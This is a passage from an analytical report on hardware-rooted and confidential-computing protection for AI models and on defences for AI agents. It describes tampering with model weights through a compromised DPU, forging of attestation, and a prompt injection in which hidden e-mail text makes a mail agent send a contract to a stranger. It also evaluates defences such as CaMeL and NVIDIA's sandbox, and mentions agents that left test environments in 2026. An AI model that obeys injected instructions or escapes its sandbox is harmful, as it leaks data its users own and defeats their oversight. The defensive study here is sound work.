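If the NPU decrypted the weights before cutting off the host's access, the host could copy them in between. The NPU must check operations because the host still writes the instructions and could, for example, add one that copies some of the weights into the output. The NPU compares the program code and its order with authentication codes from the model's owner and the hospital, and stops if they differ. It also rejects debugging commands, which could reveal the contents of its memory.

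The prototype slowed small jobs the most. GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, took 16% longer with an input of 50 tokens but only 0.91% longer with about 2,000. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the overhead was generally below 0.1%. GPT-Neo also took 50% to 71% longer to load, while the load times of the Llama models didn't measurably change.

These results show that an accelerator can protect a model without a TEE on the host, at least on one chip. They don't show the overhead for a busy service, because Dhar and colleagues processed one request at a time. The NPU had 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model, and they didn't test several linked NPUs. The security analysis was informal and excluded attacks that infer secrets from timing and similar traces.

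The trusted part is smaller than in the NVIDIA design, but it still includes a reduced version of Linux on the NPU's control processor, and that software would be hard to verify as completely as Anderson wanted. The host can still prevent the model from running, so Ascend-CC protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

### The July 2026 agenda

Experts consider confidential computing important but difficult to complete. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide agenda, ranks it fourth in importance, below a national strategy for deterring the theft of AI, better sharing of information about threats, and permission systems for AI agents.

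The ranking began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts. The researchers converted the importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, and then calculated

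cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance but only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, the lowest of the 20 projects in the published table. A shared library of security guidance scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, despite a lower importance score of 8.75. The cost-effectiveness formula divides by the number of existing efforts, so a project scores poorly if many organisations are already working on it. Confidential computing's low score therefore doesn't mean that it is a waste of money.

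One expert's rating could also have changed the project's rank considerably. Four ratings of 5 and seven of 4, for instance, average exactly 42.73 on the converted scale. With those ratings, the project would have come first if one of the seven experts had chosen 5 instead, and tenth if one of the four had chosen 4. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the experts thought the project important than that it belongs in fourth place.

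Several of the people behind the agenda have an interest in the subject because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference.

The agenda is more useful for the gaps it identifies. Attestation has no common standard across chip makers, so the hospital's software must handle Intel's and NVIDIA's reports separately. Operators lack thorough benchmarks for different models and hardware, which is consistent with the wide spread of results in the table above. Most work covers inference, although training also involves secret data, methods and unfinished versions of the model. Managing keys for many machines is another obstacle.

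Gekker and colleagues also ask how operators can monitor a TEE and respond to an incident without looking inside it. NVIDIA's protected mode disables detailed profiling of the GPU because the measurements could leak secrets. If the hospital's summaries contained another patient's details, the cloud company couldn't examine the program's memory to find out why. The developer could investigate only if it had built evidence collection into the program before launch, and the hospital would have to trust that this feature didn't also collect its records.

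## Can the protecting hardware itself be trusted?

TPCMs and TEEs both depend on hardware that an attacker can break. Even if the hardware works perfectly, it can serve somebody whose interests differ from its users'.

### How Eclypsium altered a model's answers

Many AI servers contain a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the main processor. NVIDIA promotes its BlueField DPUs as a way to secure AI data centres, partly by detecting attacks while the servers run.

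Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (October 2026) presented a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, of how an attacker who compromises this infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning. CNN's report on the research, carried by Scripps News, gives two examples. In one, the researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no way of noticing it.

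The attack works because a DPU can read and change the server's memory. As with GPUHammer, the attack changes only the copy of the weights in memory, so the stored file's hash stays the same.

The attacker needs some technical skill and usually access to a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings must be off. NVIDIA told CNN that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the protections depend on how operators configure and use them. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

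NVIDIA's reply is correct but not very reassuring, because these conditions are not rare. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is off by default in BIOS settings. Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) often have flaws too. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's own security team, reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and nine working exploits. In *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium's Stas Lyakhov describes bypassing Secure Boot on a BlueField-3 DPU and then using the DPU to attack the host's memory.

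Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it benefits from public concern about such attacks. Its demonstration shows how much damage a compromised DPU or BMC can do, but not how often attackers compromise one.

Eclypsium did not attack a TPCM, but a TPCM is also a separate processor with power over the host, and Huawei's version sits inside a BMC. An intruder who took over a TPCM could approve any program or switch off the alarms, and the host couldn't detect the takeover.

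NVIDIA's remedy also creates a dilemma for a TPCM. The operator may have to exempt a protective card from the IOMMU's limits, but an intruder who takes over that card would then be exempt too.

A separate protection system therefore helps only if it stops more attacks than it makes possible. For small probabilities, this is roughly

risk = h × (1 − b) + c

Here h is the yearly chance that an intruder takes over an unprotected host, b is the share of these attacks the protection system blocks, and c is the chance that an intruder takes over the protection system itself. Suppose h is 10% and b is 60%. If c is 1%, the total risk falls from 10% to 5%. If c is 7%, the risk rises to 11%, and the host would be safer without the protection system. Nobody has published good values for a TPCM, but c should be lower for a small, isolated module than for a BMC that administrators reach over a network.

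### Flaws in TPMs

A TPM has a much smaller attack surface than a BMC because it has no network connection of its own and accepts only a fixed set of commands, but researchers have still broken TPMs.

In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that security chips from Infineon, including TPMs, generated weak RSA keys. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two secret primes behind it. Infineon's software chose these primes according to a pattern, so an attacker with enough computing power could calculate some private keys from the public ones. In 2019, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues showed in *TPM-FAIL* that they could recover signing keys from two TPMs by measuring how long each took to sign messages. One was made by STMicroelectronics, and the other was built into Intel processors.

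The Infineon and STMicroelectronics products had both passed security certification. The manufacturers could fix these flaws with firmware updates, but Infineon's customers also had to replace their weak keys, because an update doesn't strengthen existing keys.

Researchers continue to find problems in related hardware. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an attack for guessing Windows Hello PINs. It targets the counters that are supposed to stop someone from restoring an earlier version of a computer's security state. A limit on wrong guesses doesn't work if the attacker can restore the state from before they were made. The researchers used a custom circuit board on a laptop's mainboard. On AMD systems, their attack didn't depend on a flaw in the flash memory chip.

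### Physical attacks on TEEs

Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption for a TEE's memory. If a program writes the same value to the same memory address twice, the encrypted form is the same both times. Someone watching the memory traffic can see when a value repeats, and can sometimes deduce what it is.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this weaker encryption a step back from Intel's earlier TEE for PCs. Intel adopted it to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The old limit is far too small for a large language model, so confidential AI on these processors relies on the weaker encryption.

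In 2025, three groups of attacks exploited this kind of memory encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the memory and the rest of the computer. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the interposer for that attack cost less than 50 euros. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, at $50 to $1,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on TEE.fail, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

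| Attack | Type of memory | What it does | TEEs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can read and change protected data | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data and deduces secrets, including attestation keys | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Does the same on newer servers | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

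SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects parts of programs, and SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes and also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. A dishonest operator already controls the kernel and can physically open the server.

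With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation reports, even though the machine was fully up to date and had the highest trust status. With this key they could sign false SGX and TDX reports that would pass verification even if the software ran with no protection.

This also undermined attestation for accelerators, although the researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads outside any TEE while still passing NVIDIA's confidential computing checks.

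In the hospital's case, this would let a dishonest cloud operator combine a false processor report with a genuine report from someone else's GPU. The developer's key server would release the weights key, the hospital would send its records, and the operator could read both the weights and the records.

Intel and AMD do not consider these attacks failures of their products, because they never promised to protect TEEs against physical attacks of this kind. Intel said after the first two attacks that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and it kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD ruled out any mitigation for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

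The vendors stated this limit in advance, but it takes away much of the protection that confidential computing seems to offer. A customer who wants protection from the operator has to consider that the operator can open the server. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as other ways an attacker might get access, and says that the attack can happen without leaving a trace. Unless someone controls physical access, a TEE mainly protects against people who can attack the server only remotely.

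Processors already in use are hard to fix. Intel says an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode doesn't solve the problem described in TEE.fail, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update (a correction to a processor's internal instructions).

Some users of TEEs have therefore started to check where a processor is. According to Chuang and colleagues, after TEE.fail services moved towards verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. These checks make the attack harder, but they require trusting the data centre's operator again.

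RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes special buildings to protect models from attack by the most capable states. The design restricts physical access, separates parts of the system, uses one-way data links and relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that critical components work as specified. RAND acknowledges that the fixed software and limited connectivity would make such centres unsuitable for many purposes.

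### Breaking AMD's attestation without opening the server

Two attacks on AMD processors from 2026 require no physical access, so better physical security would not have stopped them. Tom's Hardware describes one, called Fabricked, which exploits how AMD's processors set up memory routing at start-up. A malicious cloud operator can use it to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge attestation reports. The researchers reported that it worked every time.

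The other attack is more damaging because it reaches the secret from which AMD's attestation keys come. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, targeted the AMD Secure Processor, a separate small processor inside AMD's EPYC server chips that acts as their root of trust. (This Shen is Muyan Shen, not Shen Changxiang.)

AMD wanted to prevent an attacker who broke old firmware from pretending to run new firmware. Each processor therefore derives a different signing key for each firmware version, by hashing a secret root seed repeatedly. In simplified form, with versions numbered from 0 to 255, the rule is

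s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Version 3 firmware gets a key made from s₃. It can compute s₂ by hashing s₃, but finding s₄ would require inverting the hash function. An attacker who steals the key for version 3 should therefore be unable to sign as version 4.

This works only while the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the Secure Processor through old firmware and then recovered the root seed using only software. With it, they could compute the key for any version and forge a report that the firmware was fully up to date. They assumed that the attacker controls the host and can replace the firmware in its flash memory, which an administrator can often do through the BMC. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against this kind of attacker.

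Shen and Qin tested EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and their results don't show that later generations have the same flaw. They reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD had briefly acknowledged the flaw behind the first part in a 2021 bulletin, but nobody had shown publicly how to exploit it.

An update may fix the flaw that let an attacker steal a processor's root seed, but the attacker could still use the seed to compute the new signing key as soon as AMD released the update. A remote user who suspects such a theft has to reject that processor, or every processor of its generation if nobody can tell which seeds attackers have stolen.

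### Comparing the damage

The designs differ a good deal in who suffers when they fail and whether anyone can repair them:

| Failure | What the attacker gains | Who might notice | Repair of hardware in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TPM's keys leak | That machine's secrets, or the ability to sign false reports in its name | Hardly anyone, since the signatures are valid | Often a firmware update and new keys |
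| An intruder takes over a TPCM in a BMC | Control over what the host runs, and possibly its memory | An outside monitor or another chip that checks the BMC | Possible if the flaw is in firmware that can change |
| An intruder takes over a DPU | Data and weights in any host memory it can reach | Someone who checks the DPU's firmware or the model's answers | Stricter memory settings and updated firmware |
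| A TEE's attestation key leaks | Secrets from any remote user who accepts the false reports | Hardly anyone, since the signatures are valid | Often none. Users have to reject the key or the processor |

A broken TPCM mainly harms the operator that installed it, but a leaked attestation key can harm customers elsewhere, because an attacker can use it to sign false reports on another machine. The maker can revoke the key only after learning that it leaked.

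Checking a model's answers with a fixed set of test questions could easily miss a model that had changed only its answers about Taiwan.

### Who holds the keys and sets the reference values

So far the protecting hardware has failed because somebody broke it. It can also be used against a user while working as its maker intended, if somebody else controls its keys and decides which software it accepts.

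The chip's maker has the most basic power, because it certifies which chips are genuine. A customer who checks an SEV-SNP report relies on a chain of certificates that ends with AMD's root key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company puts a private signing key into each GPU during manufacturing. NVIDIA also runs a service that compares the GPU's report with reference values. A customer who uses this service therefore relies on NVIDIA for the chip, its identity and the check of its firmware.

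If NVIDIA signed malicious firmware and added its hash to the list, the firmware would pass attestation. There is no evidence that NVIDIA has done this.

Other people choose the reference values for the software above the firmware. With a TPM, the computer's owner can choose which measurements release a disk key. In confidential computing, a remote customer can decide which program may receive its data. With a TPCM, the operator usually sets the rules through the security management centre. Employees who use the machine and customers whose data are on it have no say in these rules.

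Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, warned about this imbalance in his *"Trusted Computing" Frequently Asked Questions*, first published in 2002. He argued that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. A media company could refuse to send a film to a computer that might copy it. A software company could lock documents so that competitors' programs couldn't open them, which would make it expensive for customers to switch. Anderson also feared that courts or governments could order documents to be deleted remotely.

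David Safford of IBM argued in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that critics had confused the security chip with other companies' plans for controlling content. The chip stored keys and measurements but couldn't control which programs ran, and the owner could turn it off. IBM hadn't designed it to resist an owner with physical access, so it was poorly suited to copy protection.

Safford was right about the TPM itself, which still can't stop a program. But Anderson was worried about the whole system, and a remote company can refuse service to a computer even if no chip blocks a program. Since 2021, for example, the game Valorant has required a TPM and Secure Boot on Windows 11. Owners can switch them off, but then they can't play. This restriction is far milder than the censorship Anderson feared, and it helps keep cheats out of the game.

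Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed a compromise called "owner override" in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), which would let owners knowingly make their computers report a false state to outsiders. The owner could still detect malware, but other companies could no longer use the reports to dictate which software the owner ran.

An owner override would defeat the purpose of confidential computing, because the cloud company owns the server and the hospital needs a report that the cloud company can't falsify. Anderson objected to reports that the owner can't control. Whether they are good or bad depends on who owns the machine and who wants the report. They protect a hospital from a large cloud company, but they can also give a large software company power over someone's home computer.

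Safford's defence is much weaker for a TPCM because its designers want it to block programs and stop the machine. If a company runs its own management centre, it is using the TPCM to control its own servers. The design is more worrying if an outside authority can influence the rules the TPCM enforces. If a government department monitored cloud services, as Shen Changxiang and colleagues suggest, customers would need to know whether the department could also change those rules.

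### The Chinese case for domestic hardware

If customers have to rely on a chip's maker, a government may prefer a maker under its own law. In *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2016) argue that local institutions must develop China's key security systems. They want the state to create a market for "autonomous, controllable, and trusted products" and to pay in full for replacing foreign products in the government, the armed forces and other core systems. They add that dealings with foreign technology companies are a matter of national security as well as business, and that China needs enough information about foreign products to have real control over them.

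Part of this argument is strong. AMD publishes no documentation on how it protects the root seed, so a foreign government that buys its processors has to trust that the seed is protected. Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, needed extensive reverse engineering to discover that the protection was inadequate.

Switching to a domestic chip moves control from a foreign maker and its government to a domestic maker and its government, but the chip isn't necessarily more secure. That change may suit a Chinese ministry but not a foreign customer. Zhang and colleagues also want to promote a domestic industry, and a product can do that without being harder to break.

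The same distinction applies to the Chinese cryptographic algorithms in the TCM. Using them makes China less dependent on foreign standards, and outside experts can examine the main ones because they are public. But a chip can still implement a sound algorithm badly. Experts had studied RSA for decades, yet Infineon's products generated weak RSA keys.

The dispute over NVIDIA's H20, an accelerator designed for China to comply with US export controls, shows how hard such suspicions are to resolve. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government said it would allow sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Its announcement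 contained no technical evidence that the H20 had such functions.

NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that such features would create vulnerabilities that hackers could exploit.

The accusation about the H20 is unproven on the public evidence. The regulator's concern had some basis in US politics, since the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. But the bill was about future chips, so it is not evidence about the H20. NVIDIA also had a strong commercial reason not to put a back door in the H20, because it could have lost one of its largest markets if the back door were discovered.

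NVIDIA can't prove its denial either, because finding a deliberately hidden function in a chip with billions of transistors is extremely difficult, and an attestation report signed with NVIDIA's key is only as trustworthy as NVIDIA itself. Location checks worsen the disagreement. After TEE.fail, some TEE users wanted proof that a processor was in a safe building, but a Chinese buyer might see the same function as a way for the United States to monitor the buyer's data centres.

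A maker also has power over its chips without a secret back door, because it can sign firmware that they will accept. The buyer can limit this power by keeping management networks off the internet and testing updates before installing them. These precautions protect against unwanted updates, but they can't remove something the maker put into the chip at the factory.

Open designs may reduce the need to trust one company. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have backed Caliptra, a root of trust whose design anyone can inspect. Chinese engineers could look for flaws in it as easily as American ones, but both would still have to trust the manufacturer to build the published design without adding anything to it.

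## Do these checks stop attacks that arrive through a model's inputs or an agent's tools?

Even if the hardware is sound and its maker is honest, an attacker can still send a model a picture or an e-mail. A model's output y depends on three things:

y = F(w, x)

Only the inference code and the model's weights can have reference values, so an attacker who chooses just the input doesn't have to change anything that the protection system measures.

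### Harmful data in an approved model

The simplest kind of image classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001 and an attacker shifts every number by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

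150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

People would hardly notice such a small change to each number, but a rise of 1.5 could be enough to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Real classifiers are more complicated, but tiny changes can add up in a similar way. The hashes of the code and weights stay correct throughout.

Prompt injection exploits the lack of separation between data and instructions in language models. Ordinary software keeps the two apart, for example by refusing to run data as code. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, points out that this separation collapses in an AI agent because natural language is at once the input, the program logic and the means of communication. An operator can't mark an e-mail as "not executable" when the language model has to read it to do its job.

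Poisoned training data corrupt the model before the developer approves its weights, so every later measurement of the server matches the approved weights even though the model is poisoned.

Provenance records can help a little here. They list each data item's source, collection date and processing steps, preferably with a signature at each step. A developer who collects documents from many websites can use signed records to notice if an intruder adds documents between collection and training, and to leave out websites with a bad reputation. If somebody later finds a poisoned document, the developer can look up everything else from the same website and every model trained on it.

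The records can't show whether a document is harmful. If an attacker edits a public web page before the developer downloads it, the page will be correctly listed as the source, but the document will still be poisoned. Finding the document afterwards doesn't remove its effect from the weights, so the developer may have to train the model again.

Many agents look up information in a text database, which attackers can poison. Mostafavi's survey covers both this attack and the defence of signing each entry. A signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. But if the agent saves a summary of a malicious web page, the summary's signature is still valid. Recording that the summary came from that page would be more useful, because a rule could then stop the agent from acting on it.

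### A mail agent and the four-element rule

Supporters of Trusted Computing 3.0 claim that their existing rules deal with prompt injection. According to 中华网, the trusted software base (TSB) controls an agent's tool calls in detail, based on subject, object, operation and environment, and its policy engine can block prompt injection directly.

Consider a company whose mail agent may read contracts and send mail. A stranger writes to ask about prices. Further down, in white text on a white background, the message tells any AI assistant reading it to send the company's contract with a customer to another address. The agent follows the instruction and makes two requests:

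| | Reading the contract | Sending the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The mail agent, with the correct hash | The mail agent, with the correct hash |
| Object | The contract, with the correct hash | The company's mail account |
| Operation | Read | Send |
| Environment | Working hours, an employee's account, correct measurements | The same |
| Result | Allow | Allow |

The table would be the same if an employee had asked for the mail to be sent. The rule allows the theft because none of the four elements records who wanted the contract sent.

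The claim is still partly true. If the hidden text had told the agent to delete the contracts or open the staff list, the TSB would have blocked the action, since the policy allows neither. The four-element rule limits a hijacked agent to what it may normally do, which for a mail agent includes sending documents to people outside the company.

An operator could tighten the policy by listing permitted recipients, which would block the email to the stranger but also the first email to any new customer. The operator could instead forbid the agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read a contract, but then the agent couldn't send a contract to the customer who has to sign it.

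A rule that also tracks where the recipient's address came from can be more selective:

allow sending document d to address r if and only if the four elements are approved and origin(r) is the employee or the company's address book

| Request | Origin of the address | Four-element rule | Rule with origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee types an address and asks the agent to send the contract there | The employee | Allow | Allow |
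| Hidden text tells the agent to send the contract to a stranger | A received message | Allow | Refuse |
| An employee asks the agent to send the contract to the address in a new customer's message | A received message | Allow | Refuse |
| Hidden text makes the agent tell an employee that the contract has no penalty clause | No address involved | Allow | Allow |

The rule with origin stops the theft, but it refuses a legitimate request from an employee, so the agent would have to ask for confirmation in such cases. The rule does not stop the lie in the last row, because the agent sends no mail.

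The TSB has no obvious way to find out where the address came from, because it works from inside the operating system, where the stranger's text and the employee's request are both bytes in the agent's memory. "Environment" could be read to include the address's origin, but that would fix only the wording of the rule. Whoever builds the agent has to keep track of each value from the moment it arrives.

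### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues published a design that does this, called CaMeL, in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts: two language models with different privileges, and an interpreter that runs a program and checks each tool call. Suppose an employee asks the mail agent to send a contract to the address in Lena's last e-mail. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

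1. The privileged model reads the employee's request, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program that finds the e-mail, extracts the address, opens the contract and sends it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches Lena's e-mail.
3. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so text in the e-mail can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from Lena's e-mail.
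5. Before sending the contract, the interpreter checks whether the policy lets this document go to an address from that source. If not, it blocks the mail.

If Lena's e-mail contains hidden instructions to send a second contract, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. An attacker who can alter the e-mail is more likely to succeed by replacing the address, which the program does use. The interpreter records where the address came from to catch such a replacement.

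Origins have to survive when the program combines values. If f is any operation on values a and b, the rule is

origins(f(a, b)) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)

A summary that draws on the contract and the e-mail therefore carries both origins, and the interpreter can apply the restrictions on both.

This protection relies on the policy and on the interpreter, which serves as Anderson's reference monitor, so neither model has to recognise an attack. But if the e-mail causes the quarantined model to write a false summary, the program will still show that summary to the employee, because doing so breaks no rule.

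Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as paying bills and answering mail while attackers hide instructions in the data. According to *PromptArmor* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, an attack counts as successful only if the agent completes every step of the injected task.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Outside tests support the claim about attacks but not the one about tasks, at least for the small and cheap models they used. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on three groups of AgentDojo tasks with newly generated attacks:

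| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

With no attack under way, the models completed between 32% and 61% fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. These figures are a fairer basis for comparison than results under attack because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the agent needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill, so the agent could not complete the task even with a perfect defence.

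CaMeL loses tasks partly because the privileged model has to write its program before any tool has returned a result. An ordinary agent can open a calendar, see how it lists the dates and continue from there, but CaMeL's program has to process the list correctly without the model having seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the model needs a description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable share of tasks. AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave this out. The paper describes adding it as a modest, one-time job, so a test without it would understate how well CaMeL can perform.

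Better descriptions won't help if the plan itself depends on untrusted text. For example, an employee might tell the agent to do whatever Lena's e-mail asks. CaMeL can't write a full program for this in advance, and letting the e-mail determine the steps would remove CaMeL's protection.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on a new set of attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which tries to detect injected text, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a test of 40 cases. If so, PromptArmor let through only two more attacks than CaMeL.

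On these numbers, PromptArmor looks like the better choice for a mail agent that handles harmless newsletters. CaMeL makes more sense where one successful attack would be very damaging, because a detector can catch fewer attacks once attackers tailor them to it. Simpler measures are weaker still. In tests of eight small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that 969 of 7,432 attacks, or 13%, succeeded against AgentDojo's built-in "repeat prompt" defence, which reminds the model of the user's request.

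Some newer models resist these attacks well without added defenses. In AutoDojo's tests, only 1.8% of the generated attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, the same share as against GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL. But that figure covers only the attacks tested. If a new wording gets past the model's training, no other check stops the attacker from using the agent's tools.

### An operating system for agents

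Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, apply the same principle to everything an agent does. They treat a model's output as a proposal that must pass fixed rules before it can change a file, send a message or have any other effect. The trusted computing base includes the policy engine, the permission checker, the sandbox that runs the tools and the audit log, but not the language model or the programs that search for, summarise or classify text.

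If the mail agent proposed to send a contract, the system would check that the request has a valid format and that the agent has permission to use the mail tool with this recipient. It would then apply limits on cost and on risk, such as how much sensitive data may leave the company. If the request passed these checks, the system would send the mail from a restricted environment and record the whole sequence. If the rules don't clearly settle a request, the system refuses it. Retrieved text must also carry a record of its origin, so an operator could write a rule that blocks addresses taken from received messages.

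Sharma and Shah acknowledge that deciding whether a document is confidential may require an AI classifier, which sits outside the trusted part of the system, and that the system will enforce the classifier's answer even if it is wrong. Both difficulties matter for the mail agent.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to harm. A hijacked agent could send the stranger one paragraph of the contract a day, and each email might pass every check. Sharma and Shah therefore consider checks on single actions necessary but not enough. A system that judges an agent's whole history could do better, but they expect it may again have to rely on AI to recognise suspicious patterns.

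The trusted part of this proposal is also much bigger than CaMeL's interpreter, which makes it harder to verify. Sharma and Shah describe a design and how it could run on Linux and Windows, but they report no implementation, so there is nothing to test yet.

### NVIDIA's Agent Safety Platform

In 2026, agents left test environments through permitted or misconfigured paths, so gaps in the boundary are a practical problem. NVIDIA (2026) cited such incidents when it launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. The company compares the platform to a web browser, which became safe by isolating each page instead of trusting web developers.

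The main component, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. NVIDIA's documentation says it restricts which files the agent can access, which network addresses it can reach, what its processes may do and where it can use its credentials. A separate program called the supervisor checks outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read data from a service but not make changes through it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent, and adds them to a request only after the request has passed the checks.

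OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to work out what a policy permits. Rules can combine in unexpected ways, so if an operator believes that an agent can't change a certain code repository, the prover can look for a combination of rules that would let the agent change it. The prover can't determine whether the agent should have the permissions the operator meant to grant.

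NVIDIA says an agent has no technical permission to move data out of its sandbox unless the policy explicitly allows it. The mail agent's policy has to allow outgoing mail, so the contract can still leave by email. None of OpenShell's four listed restrictions tracks where a recipient's address came from.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* lists untrusted data that redirects an agent's actions among the common security gaps, along with permitted services that move data in unintended ways. A related design in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* requires a person to approve every action that changes something. An employee who looked at the recipient would probably stop the mail to the stranger, but might miss it after reviewing hundreds of requests that day. The security company TrendAI (2026) offers a product that screens prompts for injected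 text and works alongside the platform.

The platform's other component, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), which sits on the only path between the agent and its model in NVIDIA's server design. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that Sentry can monitor this traffic without the agent's cooperation and can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its boundary. The idea is similar to the TPCM's and has the same weakness, because an intruder who takes over the DPU also controls Sentry. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers and that the company has published few details of how Sentry detects threats.

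There is little independent evidence about the platform. The *Decision Coverage Report* (2026) from ConstantX, a little-known evaluator, describes itself as the first independent attack test of NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package that runs agents in OpenShell. In March 2026, ConstantX ran 19 scenarios six times each, and all 114 runs stayed contained. But it observed no sign that OpenShell's advertised protections were working, and attributed the result to the model's refusals and silent blocking by the operating system. The test is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a capable agent seriously tried to escape. It also used a version from half a year before the launch.

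Nobody appears to have independently tested Sentry. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*, NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano said OpenShell could have stopped that summer's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody has published a reconstruction of the attack that would test his claim.

### Kxmind_TC and the fallible judge

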